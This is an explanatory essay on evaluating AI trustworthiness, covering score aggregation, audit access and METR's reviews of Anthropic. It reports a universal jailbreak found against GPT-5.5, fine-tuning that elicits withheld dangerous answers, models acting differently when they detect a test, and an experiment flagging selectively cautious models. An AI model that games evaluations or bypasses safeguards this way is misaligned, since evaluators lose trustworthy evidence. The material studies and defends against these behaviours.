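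In *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales*, Labreuche (2008) gives a more theoretical defence by showing that the Choquet integral is the only possible rule given certain information about a decision-maker's preferences and some intuitive conditions. If one accepts the conditions, this is a reason to use that kind of formula, but the hospital would still have to supply the preferences.

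### Scales

Another evaluator might regard a gap of 50 percentage points between patient groups as bad enough to score zero, and so define fairness as 100 minus twice the gap. The fairness scores of A, B and C become 10, 56 and 40. B now has the highest mean, at 70.7, followed by C at 69.3 and A at 65.0. B also has the highest geometric mean. If the evaluator instead subtracts only half the gap, the fairness scores are 77.5, 89 and 85, and C has the highest minimum. These differences come only from the choice of fairness formula, since the systems and the evidence about them are the same.

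The rules are sensitive to different features of a scale. Adding 10 points to every system's fairness score would not change the order of the means, but it could change the order of the geometric means. Doubling every fairness score could change the order of the means but not that of the geometric means. The minimum requires that equal numbers mean equally good performance, so that 78 for fairness is exactly as good as 78 for accuracy. A weighted mean requires that a point have a known value on each scale.

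Mattioli and colleagues compare the problem to combining oranges and apples, and deal with it in a separate step. Their method, part of a research programme called Confiance.ai, has four steps:

1. Arrange the attributes of trustworthiness in a tree, with the overall judgement at the root.
2. Choose a measurement for each attribute at the ends of the branches.
3. Convert each measurement to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the property is completely absent and 1 that the stakeholder is fully satisfied.
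4. Combine the converted scores up the tree.

The third step makes the main difficulty one of judgement rather than arithmetic, which seems right. The hospital has to decide how much worse a 45-point gap is than a 30-point gap, and a patient from the worse-served group might answer differently. In 2023 the fourth step was still "work in progress", so the paper does not show how well the whole method works.

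### Rankings and Arrow's theorem

An evaluator who distrusts the scales can ignore the scores and use only each metric's ranking of the systems. Each ranking then counts as one vote. In the hospital's example, A ranks above both other systems on accuracy and robustness, so it wins by two votes to one.

Majority voting does not always give a ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compares language models on accuracy, speed and answer length, using MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. No ranking of the three models agrees with all of these results. The researchers searched for such cycles and found them in 51 of the 57 subjects.

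Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but adding another model can reverse the order of two existing ones. On a test of world history, Claude-3-Opus ranked third of 15 models and GPT-3.5 ranked fifth. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude-3-Opus, and adding it to the comparison put Claude-3-Opus behind GPT-3.5, although neither model's results had changed. Similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

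The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule can avoid all such problems if it uses only rankings. With at least two metrics and three systems, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a consistent overall ranking, whatever the metrics' rankings are.
- If every metric ranks one system above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two systems depends only on how the metrics rank those two.
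- No single metric always decides the result.

Arrow's theorem is less restrictive in practice than it may sound, because real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues identify patterns that make majority voting consistent. In one of them, the systems can be arranged along a line so that each metric ranks one system highest and the others progressively lower on either side of it. The hospital's three systems fit this pattern in the order A, C, B, with accuracy and robustness favouring the A end and fairness favouring the B end. If the number of metrics is odd, this pattern guarantees a consistent majority ranking.

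In a broader test of nearly 200,000 combinations of models, metrics and subjects, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 93.65% of the time. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, where conflicts are more likely, the figure was 80.84%. When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a system that beats every other, and reporting a shortlist if there is none. Of 80 other datasets, 40 had a consistent ranking, 21 had only an overall winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 allowed a shortlist that left out at least one system.

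The theorem also does not apply to a mean of scores on fixed scales, because such a mean uses more than rankings. With fixed scales, the order of A and C depends only on their own scores. But many evaluators base the scales on the systems they are comparing, giving 0 to the worst system on each facet and 100 to the best. On these scales, the hospital's systems have means of 66.7 for A, 46.9 for C and 33.3 for B. If the hospital adds a fourth system that scores 40 on every facet, lower than the other three, the means become 82.1 for C, 81.7 for B and 79.8 for A, so A falls from first place to third.

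Rankings do not remove the need for weights either. A wins the majority vote because two of the three metrics favour it. If the hospital used three fairness metrics instead of one, and all three favoured B, B would win by three votes to two.

### When nobody has settled the weights

One rule is to discard any system that another *dominates*, meaning that the other is at least as good on every facet and better on at least one. The rule requires neither weights nor common scales, and few people would object to it, but it seldom leaves only one system. None of the hospital's three systems dominates another, so the rule discards none of them.

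Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, applied the rule to language models' results on two sets of trustworthiness tests. On TrustLLM, 11 of 21 models remained when he averaged the tests within each facet. On DecodingTrust, 7 of 8 remained.

One proposed method, *preference sampling*, draws many random sets of weights and calculates every system's weighted mean for each set. A system's score is the share of draws in which it comes first. In an example with three systems, if all sets of weights are equally likely, A comes first in 58% of draws, B in 32% and C in 10%. A hospital that cares more about fairness can make high weights for fairness more likely, and it can make the weights vary less if it is sure of its priorities.

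GPT-4 came first on both sets of tests when Steinle emphasised robustness, and Llama-2 did when he emphasised privacy. But sampling weights does not correct faults in the facet scores themselves. On DecodingTrust's fairness tests, four of the eight models scored 100 and GPT-4 scored 63.7, but one of those tests may penalise models for knowing more about existing inequality.

About half of the undominated models never came first, even in 100 million draws. Steinle concludes that these models should not count as trustworthy, since only an exceptionally narrow set of preferences would favour them. This conclusion is too strong, because preference sampling assumes that everyone's preferences take the form of a weighted mean, which disadvantages compromises. Suppose C had scored 86, 66 and 80. Neither A nor B would dominate it, but their average (86.5, 66.5 and 84) would be better on every facet.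 Whatever the weights, A or B would therefore have a higher weighted mean than C, and C would never come first. But a hospital can't buy the average of two systems, and one that required at least 85 for accuracy and 65 for fairness would have to choose C.

The scores also depend on which systems are compared. Steinle suspects that GPT-3.5 took some draws that GPT-4 would otherwise have won. A company could therefore lower the score of a rival's system by entering one similar to it.

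### How errors pass into the total

Evaluators can only estimate the facet scores, and each rule treats errors differently. Suppose every score has a standard error of σ, and the errors on different facets have a correlation of ρ. The standard error of a mean of n facets is then

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n).

If each of the three facets has a standard error of 3 points, their mean has a standard error of 1.7 points when the errors are unrelated and 2.4 points when they correlate at 0.5. Either way, A's lead of 0.7 points over C could easily be due to chance if the hospital tested the systems on different patients.

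Errors in the scores for different facets often correlate because evaluators use the same test cases for several facets. A batch of unusually difficult images could lower the scores for accuracy and robustness together. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, measured accuracy, explainability and robustness on 300 credit applications. For one model, the errors in the three scores had correlations of 0.16 to 0.60. They also ran simulations with known true totals. Confidence intervals that ignored the correlations were meant to contain the true total 95% of the time, but did so 80.2% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were too narrow when the correlations were positive and too wide when they were negative. Intervals that accounted for the correlations contained the true total 94.1% to 97.1% of the time.

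In a geometric mean, errors in low scores matter most. A one-point error in A's fairness score changes A's geometric mean by about 0.47 points, compared with 0.27 for the same error in accuracy. The minimum usually has the same error as the weakest facet's score, and errors in the other facets have no effect. But when several facets are about equally weak, random error tends to make the lowest measured score too low. If each of B's scores had a standard error of 3 points and the errors were unrelated, B's measured minimum would average about 75.5, although its true minimum is 78.

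More testing can reduce these errors, but it may not help if the data can only narrow a facet to a range. Suppose that A's fairness could be anywhere from 40 to 70 because nobody recorded which patients belong to which group. A's minimum score then also lies between 40 and 70, but its mean lies between 75 and 85. Averaging has shrunk the range from 30 points to 10, although the evaluator knows no more about fairness than before. If she leaves fairness out because she cannot measure it, the range disappears and A's mean rises to 92.5.

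### Three rules in use

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses plain averages in TrustGen, a benchmark for models that produce text or images. It converts every result to a 0 to 100 scale where higher is better, then averages the task scores within each subfacet, the subfacet scores within each facet, and finally the facet scores.

Two image generators, SD-3.5-large and HunyuanDiT, have almost the same overall scores, 68.92 and 68.84. But SD-3.5-large scores 47 for safety and 85 for privacy, while HunyuanDiT scores 64 and 63. A school that wants to keep harmful images away from children should not treat them as equivalent.

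Equal weights also don't give the facets equal influence. The robustness scores of the eight image generators all lie between 93.0 and 94.8, so robustness can change the gap between two models' averages by less than 0.4 points. Safety scores range from 47 to 94 and can change it by more than nine. Of the 19 language models, 16 have the same score for fairness as for privacy, to two decimal places. This looks like a copying error. If it is, those models' averages count one facet twice and omit the other.

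*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), a tool for evaluating AI agents, scores ten aspects of an agent's work and combines them using a weighted mean and a form of veto. Following the user's instructions and getting correct results from tools have the highest weights, 15% each, while security has 8%. With the weighted mean alone, an agent that scored zero for security but was otherwise perfect would get 92. To prevent this, the tool caps the total at 30 if the agent scores 29.9 or less for security, for reporting tool results faithfully, or for keeping to the expected steps.

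The cap is a clear improvement over the plain mean, but it makes the total very sensitive near the threshold. If an otherwise perfect agent raises its security score from 29.9 to 30, its total jumps from 30 to 94.4. The cap also doesn't apply to the other seven aspects, so an agent with a score of zero for alignment could still get 90. Nag and colleagues then report each model's average over nine tasks, which again lets high scores offset low ones. A model with one capped result of 30 and eight perfect results would average 92. Nag and colleagues describe the weights as defaults that still need to be calibrated against evidence.

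Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft report for NIST, proposed a formula for perceived trustworthiness. The user rates how much each of nine characteristics matters, and the ratings are converted to weights p that sum to 1. If m is a characteristic's measured value and r is the risk of the situation on a scale from 1 to 10, the perceived technical trustworthiness is

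the sum of p × m/r over the nine characteristics.

The draft gives two invented examples, a diagnostic system in a critical care unit (risk 10) and a music recommender (risk 2). It calculates only the contribution of accuracy, but its figures are enough to work out the totals. The diagnostic system has a weighted average of 74% and the music recommender 58%. Dividing these by the risk gives totals of 0.07 and 0.29, so the music recommender appears about four times as trustworthy.

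Stanton and Jensen intended perceived trustworthiness to be lower in riskier situations. But dividing every value by the same number cannot change which of two diagnostic systems ranks higher, so the hospital's choice would still depend on a weighted mean. The doctor in their example gives accountability the highest possible rating, yet scoring 0% on it lowers the diagnostic system's total by only 15% of the maximum. Stanton and Jensen presented the formula as an illustration and listed how to measure its terms as open questions. NIST withdrew the draft in January 2023.

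### One score or a profile

The best argument for a single score is that people have to choose between systems. A hospital that buys A instead of C has accepted worse fairness in return for better accuracy and robustness, even if nobody stated how much fairness the gain was worth. If the hospital states its rule, others can criticise the decision and the hospital can apply the same rule to its next purchase. Nag and colleagues add that it is hard to compare ten scores across many agents. Steinle points out that without a rule, researchers can declare that their own system's strengths outweigh its weaknesses. He cites a study that called its intrusion detector the most dependable because it performed best, although several rivals were simpler.

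The alternative to a single total is a *profile*, which reports each facet separately. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, argue that two systems with the same total may have profiles that cannot be ranked. They report five properties of AI agents separately and check whether one agent dominates another. They calculate a weighted total only for a setting with known priorities, and refuse to give one for all settings.

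*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that some components of trustworthiness are not interchangeable. It compares them to the capabilities that philosophers such as Martha Nussbaum consider necessary for a decent life, where plenty of one does not make up for the lack of another. This is a strong objection to rules that let one component compensate for another, but a rule can still give a single verdict without doing so if it passes only systems that meet a threshold on each component.

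Another objection to adding up scores is that, for some facets, more is not always better. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) rates organisations on eight dimensions and deliberately gives no total. One dimension is how much authority AI agents have. A safety-critical organisation may want a low level and a start-up a high one, so adding up the levels would make little sense. An evaluator could instead score how close each organisation is to the level it needs, but would first have to know what that level is.

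Some researchers try to reduce the role of human judgement when calculating the total. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) proposes representing the requirements for trustworthy AI as a network and applying PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages. This may make assessments more uniform, but someone still has to decide which requirements belong in the network. Ferrario seems more realistic in accepting that weights and rules depend on the context and the designer, and in asking evaluators to declare and justify them in a standard format.

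Supporters of a single score and supporters of a profile of facet scores disagree less than it appears, because anyone can calculate a total from a profile. A hospital can apply its own rule to published facet scores, but it cannot recover those scores from a published total. The person making the decision therefore has good reason to use a single score, while an organisation that publishes results for many different users has much less reason to publish only a total.

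### Accuracy and fairness as a pair

Evaluators often have to weigh accuracy against fairness, and they can ask whether a better system is possible as well as which existing one to choose. The *fairness-accuracy frontier* applies the dominance rule to every algorithm that could be built from the available information. Liu, Molinari and Velez describe each algorithm by three numbers: its error rate for each of two groups, and the size of the difference between the groups on some measure of fairness. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other is at least as good on all three and better on at least one.

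The skin-lesion classifier has error rates of 5% on light skin and 20% on dark skin, so its unfairness, measured as the difference, is 15 points. A version with error rates of 5% and 12% would dominate it. A version with 8% on both would not, because it does worse on light skin. The original does not dominate a version with 20% on both, because that version has no gap, even though it is worse on light skin and no better on dark skin. Such a version could be on the frontier if nothing better were possible, so being on the frontier does not prove that an algorithm is a good choice.

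The error rates are unknown when an institution observes outcomes for only some people. A lender, for example, cannot observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The method of Liu and colleagues therefore measures fairness as demographic parity, which depends on decisions but not outcomes. It then checks whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, the method constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu and colleagues have not yet published an application to real data.

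A system below the frontier can become fairer without losing accuracy, and this can matter legally. In American employment law, an employer may have to give up a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less harm to that group. The hospital software that predicted the cost of care was probably below the frontier, since changing what it predicted greatly reduced the racial bias. Similarly, for a different pair of facets, Qi and colleagues reduced one AI agent's rate of violations from 16.7% to 4.2% without making it refuse more legitimate requests.

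Even on the frontier, the first steps towards equality can reduce accuracy only slightly. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them from a minority, and approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Among the minority applicants it refuses are 100 people with a 48% chance. Approving them would reduce the number of correct decisions in this group from about 52 to about 48. It would raise the minority's approval rate by 10 percentage points and lower the lender's overall accuracy by only 0.04 points. If the next 100 people had a 30% chance of repaying, approving them would lower accuracy by ten times as much. Many of them would also default, which could harm them as well as the lender.

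The size of the trade-off therefore depends on how many people are close to the threshold and how much fairer the lender wants its decisions to be. A small loss of overall accuracy can also hide a larger loss for a minority, and making a system fairer may worsen a facet that nobody included in the comparison. Steinle describes an image-recognition algorithm that was clearly fairer than its rivals and sometimes more accurate, but almost always less robust.

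## How evaluators reach a judgement with limited access

An evaluator needs facet scores before she can combine them, and how well she can estimate them depends partly on what the developer lets her see. A hospital may be able to send photographs to the skin-lesion classifier but not to inspect the program or question the people who built it. Its patients usually see even less and have to rely on what the hospital, the manufacturer or a certifier tells them.

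### What each kind of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. *Black-box* access lets an auditor send inputs to a system and see the outputs. *White-box* access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and gradients (how much a small change to an input or a weight would change the output). With this access, the auditor can also *fine-tune* the model, or train it further. *Grey-box* access covers anything in between. *Outside-the-box* access provides information about how the developer built the system and how people use it, including training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

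For the skin-lesion classifier, each kind of access would answer a different question:

| Access | What an evaluator can do | What she might learn about the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Run test sets and search for inputs that cause failures | How often it is right on her own photographs |
| Model internals | Use gradients to find failures, study how the model reaches an output, train it further | Whether it relies on something irrelevant, such as a ruler beside the lesion |
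| Documents, data and staff | Examine the training data and the developer's decisions, and design better tests | How many training images show dark skin, and who labelled them |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least query access, because queries give concrete evidence about the particular system. Queries also work for any type of model and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. This is true of the classifier if patients send it photographs similar to those used in the audit, but a language model that detects a test may behave differently in use.

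The guarantee also fails if the developer changes the system after the test. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how experts at the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, in six hours, found a universal jailbreak that would have given users access to the model's dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that outside testers in its own programme had confirmed this. But the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's account of whether the fix worked.

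Casper and colleagues have other objections to relying on queries. A system can receive so many inputs that an auditor has to guess which ones matter, and she can easily miss a rare failure. She also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model itself may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. The difference matters if somebody later removes the filter. Finally, a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

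With access to a model's internals, the auditor can calculate which tiny change to a photograph would do most to shift the model's diagnosis from "melanoma" to "harmless", instead of trying changes at random. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model has but does not normally show. For example, a language model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may explain it after a little more training.

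White-box and outside-the-box access give auditors different information, and neither includes the other. An auditor could have all of an image classifier's weights without knowing how its makers chose the training images, or have every document about it without ever seeing it examine a photograph. Casper and colleagues want auditors to state what access they had, because readers cannot interpret the results without knowing this.

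Developers have reasons to limit access, including the risk that someone will steal the weights. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. They suggest letting auditors run any procedure they like on a model through an interface that prevents copying, or work in a secure room under a legal agreement. When they wrote, in early 2024, the known voluntary audits of leading proprietary models had involved queries and limited documentation.

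### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By October 2026, at least one developer was giving outside evaluators much more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious users and some was commercially sensitive. Outsiders would instead examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

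METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. This is not a facet of any one system's trustworthiness, but the evaluators faced the same problems of access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR therefore had extensive outside-the-box access to those models but not even black-box access. This seems reasonable, since queries could have shown how good each model was but not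 why the company was improving them faster.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the published assessment. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, such as estimates of algorithmic progress.

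METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more serious than if METR had only copied down a number, because readers have to trust its honesty and also its judgement on points where METR says researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. Redactions do not always matter so much. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR researcher Lucas Sato listed what it had redacted and said that none of it had affected the conclusions.

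A document without redactions can also leave out the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is about a report that Anthropic issued in February 2026, and it mentions no redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see.

Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR's dependence on companies for access is harder to remove, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its access in future. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing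 power between safety and capabilities.

The public still learned more from the assessment than from Anthropic. In August, Brinsa reports, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Both versions may be accurate, but they leave different impressions. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

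Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR has a stronger case than it was free to publish, and suggests that Congress subpoena the evidence. The inference may be right, but readers cannot confirm it. A subpoena would at least let Congress, which does not depend on the company's goodwill, see the evidence.

### From cues to a judgement

Even an evaluator with generous access has only cues, and she may read them badly. Schlicker and colleagues base their account of this on the *lens model* of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which an observer sees a hidden property through cues, as if through a lens. Psychologists use a simple equation to separate the possible causes of a poor judgement:

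accuracy of judgement = predictability of the facet from the cues × consistency of the judge × match of weights.

Suppose a buyer rates a hundred classifiers on their accuracy on dark skin. The accuracy of her judgement is the correlation between her ratings and the true accuracies. *Predictability* is the correlation between the true accuracies and the best possible weighted sum of the cues. *Consistency* is the correlation between her ratings and the weighted sum of the cues that best reproduces them, so it falls if she rates similar classifiers differently on different days. The *match of weights* is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and it falls if, for example, she gives too much weight to the brand.

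The equation follows from dividing both quantities into two parts. The facet equals the best weighted sum of the cues plus a remainder that this sum does not predict. The rating equals the buyer's own weighted sum plus a remainder. If the two remainders are unrelated, the facet and the rating can correlate only through the weighted sums. (The full equation has another term for cases where the remainders are related, for instance because the buyer has noticed a combination of cues that a simple sum misses.)

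With values of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, the accuracy is

0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.50.

If training made the buyer perfectly consistent and gave her the ideal weights, the last two factors would be 1 and her accuracy would rise to 0.7. Raising it further would require better cues, because her current ones don't reflect some of the differences between classifiers. If better cues raised predictability to 0.9 and the other two factors stayed at their current values, her accuracy would be 0.65.

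Limited access can severely restrict how accurately an evaluator judges a system. Suppose that classifiers' manuals give only overall accuracy, from tests in which 90% of the images show light skin, and that accuracy varies as much between classifiers on light skin as on dark skin. If accuracy on light skin is unrelated to accuracy on dark skin, the overall figure has a correlation of only 0.11 with accuracy on dark skin. If the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.8, that figure rises to 0.84. Even the most careful evaluator who relies on the manuals may therefore judge accuracy on dark skin very well or hardly better than chance, and can't tell from the manuals which is the case.

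A correlation also ignores errors that are the same for every system. A buyer who overestimated every classifier by ten percentage points would still have perfect accuracy as the equation defines it. She would choose the best classifier available, but she would believe that one with 80% accuracy met a 90% requirement.

### How people misuse cues

Research on websites suggests which cues people notice. Liao and Sundar cite a survey of 2,500 people, who most often mentioned the look of a site's design as their reason for trusting or distrusting it. In focus groups with 109 people, participants relied on shortcuts such as trusting a familiar name or a site that others recommended. Judging software is somewhat different, but Schlicker and colleagues warn that people who know little about an AI system may likewise take a polished interface or a famous logo as a sign of accuracy.

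Relevant cues can mislead too. Liao and Sundar point to many experiments in which even technically sound explanations led people to rely too much on AI, with novices among the most vulnerable. A patient may feel reassured when the classifier highlights the irregular border of a mole, but the diagnosis can still be wrong. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that people's estimates of a system's accuracy also vary with how difficult its task seems. People tend to overestimate some systems at first, and to underestimate a system after seeing it fail.

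Lay people often trust a few experiences of their own more than a large test, and may well remember them better, even when the test is much stronger evidence. Suppose an app examines five moles on a patient with dark skin and is right each time. This is (0.9/0.8)⁵, or about 1.8, times as likely if the app's accuracy on dark skin is 90% as if it is 80%. But suppose a published test on dark skin found 48 of 60 answers right. That result is about 14 times as likely if the accuracy is 80% as if it is 90%, so the combined evidence favours 80% by about eight to one.

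She also needs to know that the five answers were right. According to Schlicker and colleagues, people seem more likely to recognise a system's failure when they could do the task well without it. Few patients can diagnose melanoma, so she may not notice a wrong answer.

Liao and Sundar want designers to choose cues according to how their intended users will interpret them. They also recommend *expensive* cues, which take resources to produce and so discourage deception. An independent test on dark skin might be one, whereas a friendly voice is easy to give to any system, good or bad. But an expensive cue can still be irrelevant, as when a large company pays for an elaborate audit of the wrong facet. A small company with a better classifier may not be able to afford any audit.

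### Verdicts passed from one assessor to another

Most people who rely on a system never examine it. Schlicker and colleagues call a cue *primary* if it comes directly from the system and *secondary* if it comes from someone else's assessment. Secondary cues save time and let people benefit from expertise they lack, but they also reflect the standards of whoever produced them.

A certificate for the skin-lesion classifier shows how this can go wrong. In the manufacturer's test of 1,000 images, the classifier was right on 94.4% of all images but only 85% of those showing dark skin (51 of 60). The manufacturer wanted to beat the best existing product and reports only the overall figure. A certifier that requires 90% overall accuracy gives the classifier a "trustworthy AI" label. A hospital manager who wants shorter waiting lists assumes the label settles the medical question and buys the classifier.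 A doctor then tells a dark-skinned patient that the hospital uses certified software. The patient requires 90% accuracy on skin like hers and assumes that somebody has checked this.

Nobody lied, but the result for dark skin was lost when the manufacturer reported a single figure, and the certifier could have recovered it only by running its own test. The patient and the certifier also had different standards, and neither knew it. Publishing the separate results would solve the first problem. Printing the standard on the certificate would help with the second, because the patient would see that "90% overall" is not what she asked for, but she still would not know how accurate the classifier is for her.

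The chain can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the patient initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the classifier is good enough, and that each favourable verdict is three times as likely if it is good enough as if it isn't. If the verdicts of the certifier, the hospital and the doctor were independent, they would raise her confidence to 27/28, or about 96%. But all three rest on the same test, so they should raise it only to 75%, and to less if the test hardly covered dark skin.

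Some secondary cues are deliberately false, such as the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Schlicker and colleagues mention. A certifier that only reviews what a manufacturer sends would struggle to notice such fraud, so it needs some primary cues of its own.

Users may also report faults to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer then changes the classifier, the certificate describes a version that nobody uses any more. A useful certificate would therefore state the version and the standard, and give the number of images and a separate verdict for each skin type.

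### Different kinds of evidence

If one test may be wrong, an evaluator can look for evidence of another kind. For the classifier, they could test it on images of dark skin, count the dark-skin images in the training data and read patients' complaints. If all three suggest a weakness, a single mistake is unlikely to explain the agreement. Three tests on images from the same clinic would be less convincing, because the same dermatologists may have mislabelled the images in all three. If the errors of such tests correlate at 0.5, the standard error of their average is at least 71% of a single test's, however many tests are averaged.

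Different kinds of evidence may also measure different things. In informal polls that Brinsa describes, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company's progress was about two times faster. Both figures could be right, because a researcher who prepares an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result. Their average would not be a meaningful estimate of either speedup. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

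No variety of sources can supply a fact that all of them lack, such as the patients' skin tone.

### Ranges and "not established"

Reporting a range shows some of the uncertainty. An evaluator can compare the range with the standard and give one of three verdicts. The system meets the standard if the whole range lies above it and fails if the whole range lies below it. Otherwise the verdict is *not established*, which corresponds to the empty box on Schlicker and colleagues' requirement list. If the requirement is 90% for each skin type, the manufacturer's test shows that the classifier meets it for light skin, where the interval is 93% to 96%. For dark skin, the interval is 74% to 92%, so the verdict is not established.

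A confidence interval covers only the uncertainties included in its calculation. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, the interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models to include. Someone who saw only this interval would have been too confident, because other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions about task difficulty fitted the data about equally well, and including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4.

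The certifier must also decide how to treat a result of "not established". Counting it as a pass means a manufacturer can gain by testing on very few dark-skin images, but counting it as a failure means rejecting many good systems. A classifier must get at least 59 of 60 images right for its interval to lie entirely above 90%. A classifier whose true accuracy on dark skin was 95%, as good as on light skin, would pass only about one time in five. With 240 images, it would pass about three times in four.

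A hospital could also use the classifier only for light-skinned patients until there is better evidence, and have a dermatologist see everyone else. That protects dark-skinned patients if the classifier works poorly for them, but if it works well, they will have waited longer without any benefit. The verdict "not established" accurately describes the evidence, but the hospital still has to decide which patients bear the risks of that uncertainty.

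### Assurance cases

An *assurance case* is a written argument that a system meets a stated requirement in a stated setting. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the classifier, the smaller claims might be that it was right often enough in the test, that the test images were labelled correctly, that they resembled images of the clinic's patients, that the clinic has the version the manufacturer tested, and that staff use it as intended. A test score directly supports only the first claim.

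METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what the public version left out.

When a developer sets out its argument that a risk is low, reviewers can say exactly where the argument fails. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly. METR (2026) was more critical of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report, where it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One fault was the use of a staff survey, which provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, framing and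 coarse questions.

An argument with many steps can be weaker than it looks. If each of the five claims about the classifier is 95% likely to be true, and the claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is only 77%. The developer usually chooses the claims, so a reviewer has to check the stated ones and look for missing ones.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for audits of this kind. She argues that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. She concludes that the evidence should be public, because a field cannot develop standards from judgements that others cannot examine. This conflicts with Anthropic's reasons for redaction. Her argument is strongest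 for new and poorly understood risks. Established methods exist for measuring the classifier's accuracy, so a competent auditor's private check of it would be quite valuable.

### Improbable patterns of answers

An evaluator who has only queries can still look for signs that a system behaved unusually in a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a method from educational testing, where a pupil who fails easy questions and passes hard ones may have cheated or stopped paying attention. Suppose a model of ordinary ability has a 90% chance of passing one item and a 20% chance of passing another. Passing only the easy one has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, while passing only the hard one has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. The score is one out of two either way, but the second pattern is suspicious. Over a whole test, the researchers calculate

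l_z = (l − expected l) / standard deviation of l,

where l is the logarithm of the probability of the model's answers. A very low value means that the pattern is improbable for a model of that ability.

They tried this on 196 harmful requests from HarmBench. To imitate a system that behaves better in tests, they told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models had to do this for every request, some only in the category where they were weakest, and some only when a certain phrase appeared. The researchers set the threshold to flag 10% of ordinary models, and the method then caught at least 80% of cases in which a model was selectively cautious.

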